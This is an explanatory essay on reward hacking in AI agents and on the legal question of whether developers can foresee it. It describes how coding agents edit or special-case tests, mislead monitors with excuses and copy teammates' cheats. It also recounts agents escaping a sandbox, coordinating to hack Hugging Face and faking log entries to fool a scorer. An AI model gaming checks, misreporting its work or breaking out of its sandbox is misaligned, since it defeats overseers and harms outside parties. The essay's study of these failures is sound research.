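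The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, and some wrote programs that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer. Others counted how many times the tests had called a function and changed the answer on a later call, or returned an object that the computer would treat as equal to anything. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14% of the time. A designer who foresaw only test editing would have prevented most of Claude's cheating but much less of GPT-5's.

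Agents also cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs time to understand a large program even to cheat. This is consistent with cheating bringing the largest gains on hard tasks during training, because those gains affect how a habit forms, and the researchers tested models that had finished training.

Some simple changes made a large difference. The table shows GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests.

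| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The loosest instructions on LiveCodeBench were to pass all the tests, while the strictest were to stop if the agent found a faulty one. The effects of stricter instructions and of an option to call for a person varied between models. o3 still cheated on 33% of the LiveCodeBench tasks under the strictest instructions, and the option to call for a person reduced cheating much less in Opus 4.1 than in GPT-5.

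Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing one submission with allowing several and telling the agent after each which tests had failed. On average, the extra submissions raised honest success on SWE-bench from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%.

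Zhong and colleagues then used other language models to look for cheating in the records of successful runs. These monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case the task was to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer one of them. Opus 4.1 passed the test and justified its change as "backward compatibility", meaning that older software would keep working. The monitor accepted the explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

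Monitors may do better when they can read an agent's reasoning. METR (2025) studied models given clues they could use only by reasoning in writing. An automated monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning that the model had used the clue.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Impossible tasks show what an agent does when it can succeed only by cheating. The security company Gray Swan has a reward-hacking benchmark that measures how often agents cheat when they could do the work properly. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

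The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. The differences among the lowest rates are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low rate can come from a single scenario, because a model that cheated in every run of one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

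Besides tampering with tests, Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This resembles the robot that clears the floor by pushing toys under the sofa, except that the agent harmed someone outside the task.

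### Why the rates can't be compared

The cheating rates of 76% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra can't be compared directly, because GPT-5 could pass only by cheating, while GPT-6.2 Astra could complete its tasks honestly. The difference therefore doesn't show that agents almost stopped cheating within about a year. Agents may well have improved, but showing it requires running both models on the same test.

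Reported cheating rates can differ greatly even on one benchmark. Cybench is a set of security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) contrasts three results on it. One audit, by the US standards agency NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of passes.

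Part of the difference comes from the denominator. In Kouremetis's experiment, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but did so honestly only 26.1% of the time. The same runs therefore give two rates:

Cheated passes as a share of all runs: 41.5% − 26.1% = 15.4%

Cheated passes as a share of passes: 15.4 / 41.5 = 37.1%

The rest can come from the choice of models, their access to the internet, the instructions and how researchers look for cheating. If agents cheat in 20% of runs, a monitor that catches 42% of cheats would flag about 8% of runs, and one that catches 89% would flag about 18%. This example uses detection rates that Zhong and colleagues measured and ignores false alarms.

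Government evaluators give this warning about their own figures. NIST had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, but it describes the totals as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise calls its results lower bounds. Its definition of cheating also differs from Zhong and colleagues' definition, because it counts an agent as cheating if the agent goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

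Reports from users are further evidence that coding agents tamper with tests outside evaluations. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model labelled 45 as test tampering. Nobody verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often tampering happens because nobody knows how many sessions led to no complaint.

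### From one cheat to other misbehaviour

A coding agent that fakes a test result wastes its user's time. Researchers at Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research studied a more serious possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking In Production RL* (November 2025). They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they selected real tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating could work, and rewarded the model for passing the tests.

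The researchers expected the model to cheat, and it did. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. It reasoned deceptively about its goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims and sometimes undermined human oversight, although the rewards were not designed to encourage any of these behaviors.

Anthropic said the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour surprised it, though the cheating itself did not. But the researchers had prepared evaluations of other misbehaviour, so they must have considered this possible. Zhong and colleagues recount that an earlier Anthropic study, by Carson Denison and colleagues in 2024, found that models trained on simple tasks with exploitable rewards went on to cheat in more complex ones, and sometimes altered their own reward. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained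 to write insecure code gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects. By November, a designer who knew this research could have foreseen the kind of result, but could hardly have foreseen how sharply the misbehaviour would rise or on which evaluations.

The researchers limited the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They think this worked because the model had earlier been trained on human writing, in which characters who cheat tend to do other bad things too. On this account, rewarding cheating that the instructions forbid also reinforces disobedience and whatever else goes with it, while rewarding cheating that they permit reinforces something closer to following orders.

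The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, concedes that this strategy "sounds insane" but defends it on the grounds that a model can learn how to produce a behaviour without adopting it, as long as training keeps the two distinct. The blogger doubts that the method would work fully on a sufficiently advanced system.

The technique, now known as inoculation prompting, also has practical limits. In a separate post, Anthropic reports that it can be hard to choose an effective wording in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. In the November study, the model went on faking its results even with the technique. However, Anthropic's post mentions work by Azarbal and colleagues in which similar instructions during reinforcement learning reduced the cheating itself.

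### Copying a teammate

Cheating can also spread without training, through what agents read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results.

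When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when only the label was changed to "rejected", and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

The habit carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a different task with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record, so the exposure added 38 percentage points.

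In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Someone who had tested each agent alone could have measured the 2% rate accurately and still not foreseen the 44%. This matters because developers increasingly run agents in large numbers, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. If a monitor rejects a bad submission but leaves it where other agents can read it, they may still copy the cheating.

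### Finding the exploit before the agent does

Developers can check a test for faults before training by submitting solutions that obviously deserve to fail, such as one that changes nothing, one that only edits the tests, and one that hard-codes the expected answers. If the scoring program rewards any of them, the model will probably learn to exploit the same fault during training.

Zhong and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their altered SWE-bench tasks. Each set of tests should have rejected both the original repair and an empty one. The researchers discarded tasks whose tests accepted either, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with one altered answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. A language model had written the alterations, so these percentages can't be applied to training tasks in general. Still, a very simple check can find faults in tasks that looked ready to use.

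Instructions that list forbidden methods are a weaker safeguard. Kouremetis tried three prompts on each of 23 tasks. The harshest prompt named prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when given a prompt against it. Some agents also moved from searching the web for solutions, which the designer had foreseen, towards probing the systems that ran the test.

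*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) presents a benchmark with exploits deliberately planted in ordinary programming and command-line tasks, so software can detect when an agent uses one. The researchers vary how much the prompt reveals about the exploit to test whether a warning also protects against cheats it doesn't mention.

Planted faults could also measure how good an audit is. Software engineers have used this approach, known as error seeding, since the 1970s. If an auditor finds a of the p planted exploits, as well as u real ones, a simple estimate of the number of real exploits is

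N = u × p / a

If the developers plant 20 exploits and the auditor finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones, the estimated total of real exploits is 6 × 20 / 15 = 8, so about two remain unfound. The calculation assumes that real exploits are as easy to find as planted ones. Developers can plant only what they have thought of, so a high hit rate is weak evidence that the auditor would find a mechanism nobody has imagined, such as the box surfing in hide-and-seek.

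### A model that failed its tests

Testing after training can still catch a problem before it reaches users. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October.

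Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, cites OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, in reporting that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other concerned how it reported its actions. Both apply to coding agents, since an agent that edits a test it was forbidden to change exceeds its scope, and one that then announces a successful repair misreports its work. The designers of these evaluations did not need to foresee a particular trick, because each evaluation compared what the agent did with what it was allowed to do or said it had done.

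In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan used its own scenarios, so this result doesn't show how the model would have done on the evaluations that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception.

OpenAI had evaluations for both kinds of failure, so it must have foreseen them. Those evaluations don't show whether anyone expected GPT-6.1 Astra to do worse than the model before it. A forecast dated before the tests, like the ones OpenAI's researchers recorded for GPT-5.4, would show this.

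## The July 2026 break-in and the legal question of foreseeability

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The broadcaster KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. California sued on 16 November, and its Attorney General's Office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

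### Cheating on a test that could not be passed

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In the second week of July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

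Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not really allow an attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times

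Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what those agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with each other through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

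Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they looked for ways to make a cheat look honest. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for answers, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees that many agents continued the attack days after they had found the correct flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

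The agents divided up the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had taken on jobs that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined in. Many recognised that this was outside their task, and one carried on after writing that it was "arguably unauthorized". By 13 July agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

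The agents also tried to falsify records of their work. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked entries, in which an agent appears to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small tests of this technique. In the cases they examined, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. These statements are more direct evidence of intended deception than the earlier cases, although written reasoning is not always reliable.

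Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts because the transcripts were so long, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Wijk's team also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether such misbehaviour emerged "suddenly or unexpectedly", but that question was outside the agreed scope of this investigation. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI could have foreseen therefore comes from OpenAI.

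### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI had known about this kind of behaviour for years. Its account of the break-in includes a picture of the *CoastRunners* boat. OpenAI described a closer precedent in its September 2024 safety report for the o1 models. During a hacking test, one of the models faced a challenge that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model got into the system that ran the challenge and obtained the flag from there. OpenAI remarked that the model had gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible. In April 2025, the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses severe risks, listed models undermining safeguards as a subject for further research.

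OpenAI also names unauthorised network activity among the risks its test environment was built to contain. Between May and July, its staff received several signs that the environment was failing to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No response on record |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet from an environment meant to block it | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
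| 27 June | Some probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff investigated an alert, identified an improvised message board and advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | They overloaded a shared service, over which some had gained administrator control | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and closed known routes, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | They rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | OpenAI's next recorded alert came on 19 July |

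OpenAI states that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But one team had seen it in use in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had recognised what it was. The company's relevant knowledge had apparently not reached the people deciding whether to resume testing. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

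OpenAI had also run the test without the filters that stop its released models from hacking, the instructions that tell them to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using its standard product setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The filters had to be removed because they would have hidden how well the new models could hack. It is less clear why the instructions had to be removed, since an agent can attack its assigned target while obeying a rule to leave other computers alone.

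The scale of the attack was harder to predict. Researchers had warned about collusion between AI agents in general terms, as in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Yet OpenAI itself had trained the models to persist and collaborate, and researchers outside the company had already reported that agents often cheat on impossible tasks.

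Even the choice of target had a precedent. In May, agents in other training runs had used Hugging Face credentials they found online, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting their activity to the July attack. In the terms used for earlier cases, OpenAI had foreseen the kind of failure and some of its staff had seen the mechanism at work, but there is no sign that anyone foresaw this instance.

### How courts judge foreseeability

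Negligence law deals with a similar question about how exact foresight must be. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. The harm must also be of a kind for which the defendant can fairly be held responsible. Foreseeability matters to more than one of these requirements.

In deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care, courts consider how likely the harm was, how serious it would have been and how much it would have cost to prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

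B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that pausing the tests to investigate the message board would have cost $200,000, and that a break-in would cost other companies $20 million. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 1%. A company can thus be negligent about something it considers unlikely.

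Courts also limit which consequences a careless defendant has to answer for. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a leading California case, Charles Bigbee was in a telephone booth near a busy road in Los Angeles when a drunk driver's car came towards it. He tried to get out, but the door jammed. A car had already hit an earlier booth at the same spot. The state's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the accident foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on "the general character of the event or harm", not exactly how it happens.

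Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. One of its examples is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If the child drops the gun and breaks her toe, the hunter is not liable, because the risk that made handing it over careless was that she might shoot someone.

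The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted and burned a bystander. A splash was foreseeable, but a then unknown chemical reaction had caused the eruption. England's Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the judges regarded the eruption as a different danger from a splash.

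The break-in can also be described broadly or narrowly. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of cooperating agents would hack a company to find out how a test was scored. It is much easier to predict that hacking agents might get out of a test and into someone else's computers, and isolation is supposed to prevent this. Under *Bigbee*, a court would probably use something like this broader description. The scale of the attack would then matter less for liability than for how much damage OpenAI had to pay for.

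### Whether an unplanned act breaks the chain

A defendant can also argue that the blame lies with a later event, which lawyers call a superseding cause. Matthew Scherer warned in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that courts might treat what a learning system experiences after its design as such a cause. The designers would then escape liability, and victims might have no one to claim against.

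In *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), law professor Ryan Calo imagines a hybrid car whose engineers give it the objective of saving fuel and let it experiment. The car learns that it does best when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine in the garage overnight and kills the household with carbon monoxide. The engineers had expected collisions and breakdowns, but not carbon monoxide poisoning. Calo argues that the victims' families could struggle even under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, because courts still ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that category of harm.

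In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by contrast, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards of care, because the programs themselves have no intentions that it can judge. On this view, designers' liability depends mainly on whether they took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, even if the system's behaviour surprised them.

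Gabriel Weil supports broader liability but doubts that negligence law can provide it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil points out that a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and for some dangers nobody may know of one. Weil therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for the harm even if they were careful.

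The argument that emergent behaviour breaks the chain of causation is weak in the Hugging Face case. The engineers in Calo's example had never considered exhaust fumes, whereas OpenAI had built barriers to keep its agents off the internet. It is hard to call an event a superseding cause when a precaution existed to stop it. Even the drunk driver in *Bigbee* did not automatically relieve the telephone company of responsibility, and the agents were OpenAI's own. Weil's objection also has less force here, because the record suggests at least two precautions OpenAI could have taken: pausing the tests once staff had recognised the message board, and keeping the instructions to stay within bounds. Calo's argument would fit CycleGAN's hidden code better, although that code injured no one.

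### California's lawsuit

California's complaint, however, relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on negligence, so the court may not have to apply the test from *Bigbee*. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

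California argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. These allegations concern actual knowledge as well as foreseeability, which can be important in nuisance cases. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was hazardous.

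OpenAI's chronology supports much of the claim about missed signs, but other parts of the complaint are weaker evidence of foresight. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only incidents before the attack could have served as warnings, and the total doesn't show how many came before it. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosures from October and November about agents that disabled monitoring and the difficulty of supervising more capable models. These disclosures may show that the danger continued, but they don't show what the company knew in July.

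The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. California states that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it publicly, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

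OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes his complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair objection to suing only one company, but it makes it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Common practice also does not necessarily excuse a defendant. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

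California had been investigating for months before it sued. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state's Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had also issued a subpoena in August. California complains that OpenAI provided little more than public information and redacted messages, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. A public-interest law nonprofit has also sued in a California court, claiming that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

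California filed its case less than three weeks before 5 December 2026, and defendants in the state normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. The internal messages from May to July would show who knew about the message board and what they expected to happen, but they may become public only if the case reaches the exchange of evidence.

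## General arguments about what can be foreseen

Researchers disagree about how much anyone can foresee. Some think nobody can predict in detail what a sufficiently capable system will do, while others think designers can learn a good deal from an objective about how training will exploit it. A court asks the narrower question of what one company could have foreseen, given its own records.

### Predicting a smarter player

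In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, explains why Deep Blue's programmers could not have known its moves in advance. Anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The programmers did know that it would try to win, so they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

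A thought experiment in the article shows that these are separate predictions. Suppose an observer estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about either program's next move. But an unlikely move is probably stronger than the observer realised if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

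Designers who train a network can often be confident that its score will rise without knowing how the network will raise it. If the score is a proxy for what they want, the network may raise it by cheating.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so accurate prediction must be impossible.

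Yampolskiy's proof refutes only the claim that a person can predict every decision an AI makes unaided. A chess novice can correctly predict that Deep Blue will take an undefended queen. A developer can also predict a program's output by running a copy on the same input, which takes a computer but no great intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict better than chance, and concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe.

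In this form, neither argument applies to CycleGAN, because both depend on a system that chooses actions better than its predictor does, and CycleGAN has no such ability. Training moved its weights in whatever direction lowered the loss, and a person who had thought of the hidden code could have explained why it would work.

Yampolskiy also cites results that don't depend on intelligence. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem only concerns methods that must work for every program, and anyone can find out what CycleGAN produces by running it, because its training stops after a fixed number of steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the results of some processes can be learned only by running them, is more relevant and may well apply to the exact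 code CycleGAN learned. Yet Yampolskiy also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes are predictable in outline even when their details are not. A prediction that G would hide the photograph in faint noise is an outline of this sort.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives a better reason why a simple system can surprise people. A program that is less competent than a person overall may search a part of a rich domain that people find hard to search. Yudkowsky thinks this describes most anecdotes about surprising algorithms. A person can consider every possibility in noughts and crosses, but the number of different 256 × 256 colour images has more than 473,000 digits.

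The same article describes a stronger kind of surprise. People in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the physics that makes it work. This suggests testing any exploit by asking whether the designers would have understood it from a sketch. CycleGAN's designers surely would have, since everything needed to explain the code was in print by March 2017. The engineers who evolved a radio knew what an aerial was, and the hide-and-seek team had written the rule that made box surfing possible, so in all three cases the difficulty was in thinking of the idea.

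### A theorem about proxies

Skalse and colleagues provide the most general argument that designers can foresee the kind of failure, though not its form. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves one total and worsens the other.

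Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns one proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none. The owner would rather have the other two rooms clean, so the pair made up of the proxy and the owner's true reward is hackable.

A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. A policy that wins on this proxy wins by at least one point, and the kitchen it may have neglected is worth only one. The protection disappears if the robot can act at random:

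| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic every day | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten, at random | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now favours the policy that the owner likes less.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may involve chance). The only exceptions are pairs in which one reward function is constant, so that every policy earns the same, and pairs that rank all policies identically. Only the first exception appears in the paper's abstract.

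The proof relies on the fact that the expected total is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) measures how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. If two rewards weigh these frequencies differently, some small shift in behaviour will raise the total for one reward and lower it for the other. These shifts can be arbitrarily small because policies can choose actions at random. The problem remains among policies that already score well, because small shifts are still possible there. If the list of policies is finite, useful unhackable pairs of rewards can exist, as the safe proxy for the cleaning robot shows.

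The theorem supports the expectation that almost any proxy can diverge from its purpose, but it doesn't show that training will exploit the difference. In the authors' words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem proves that there is a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, without considering how training moves between policies or how likely it is to reach that pair. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts cases where excellent behaviour happens to earn a low proxy reward, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. Training on the proxy is unlikely ever to produce such behaviour.

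The theorem also applies regardless of the size of the gap. Suppose the proxy counts all three rooms but gives 0.99 points for the kitchen instead of 1. This pair is hackable too, although the owner could never lose more than a hundredth of a room by following the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict". Because nearly every proxy fails it, a designer can't use it to tell a dangerous proxy from a nearly perfect one.

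That requires measurement. Pan and colleagues found harmful gaming in five of their nine flawed rewards, and Gao and colleagues used curves to estimate when a reward model will begin to mislead. The theorem also covers only rewards for actions in a finite set of situations, so it does not formally apply to CycleGAN's loss, though the idea behind it does.

### Working back from the score

A more ambitious claim is that designers can predict the mechanism by asking what would improve the score and whether training could get there. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky describes the mistake this is meant to prevent. Let U be the objective and V the designers' real purpose. The designers consider some options, find that x has the highest U among them, and are pleased because x is also good for V. The system searches a wider range of options, and finds a y for which

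U(y) > U(x), but V(y) is far below V(x)

Yudkowsky suggests that people overlook the highest-scoring option because they look only for options that are normal and good by their own standards. The remedy is to ignore the purpose for a while and look for whatever scores highest. With CycleGAN, this means asking how the network could restore the photograph perfectly, regardless of what the map is for.

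Yudkowsky once publicly predicted how an AI could exploit a proposed reward. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for improvements in how well it could compress its observations, and expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that it would instead motivate the AI to build a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. A million encrypted zeros look random and take about a million bits to store. Once the key is known, a few hundred bits are enough, so each new key yields a gain of nearly a million bits, which few scientific discoveries could match.

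The prediction came from the objective alone, and nobody trained such a system. It shows that a person can work out what would score highest, but not that training would reach it.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written the study of flawed rewards with Pan, tried to address both questions in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* (2023). Steinhardt proposed two principles for predicting abilities that appear only as models grow. The first is that an ability is a good candidate if it would lower the training loss but existing models lack it. The second is that a complicated method often overtakes a simple one once models become good enough to carry it out. For example, writing out a chain of reasoning made small language models less accurate and large ones more accurate.

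Steinhardt predicted that models trained on human ratings would increasingly deceive their raters, in the functional sense of the word. More data would teach models about raters' blind spots, longer conversations would let them adapt to individuals, and internet access would let them manufacture evidence. Steinhardt gave a more than 50% chance that both deception and long-range planning would lead to reward hacking in future models.

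Later events have largely matched this forecast. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), found that standard training on human feedback made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers as correct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for ways to make a cheat appear honest and put faked entries in their records, which resembles the manufactured evidence. But the forecast was hard to prove wrong because it had no deadline and no agreed test, and models were already gaming their rewards before Steinhardt made it.

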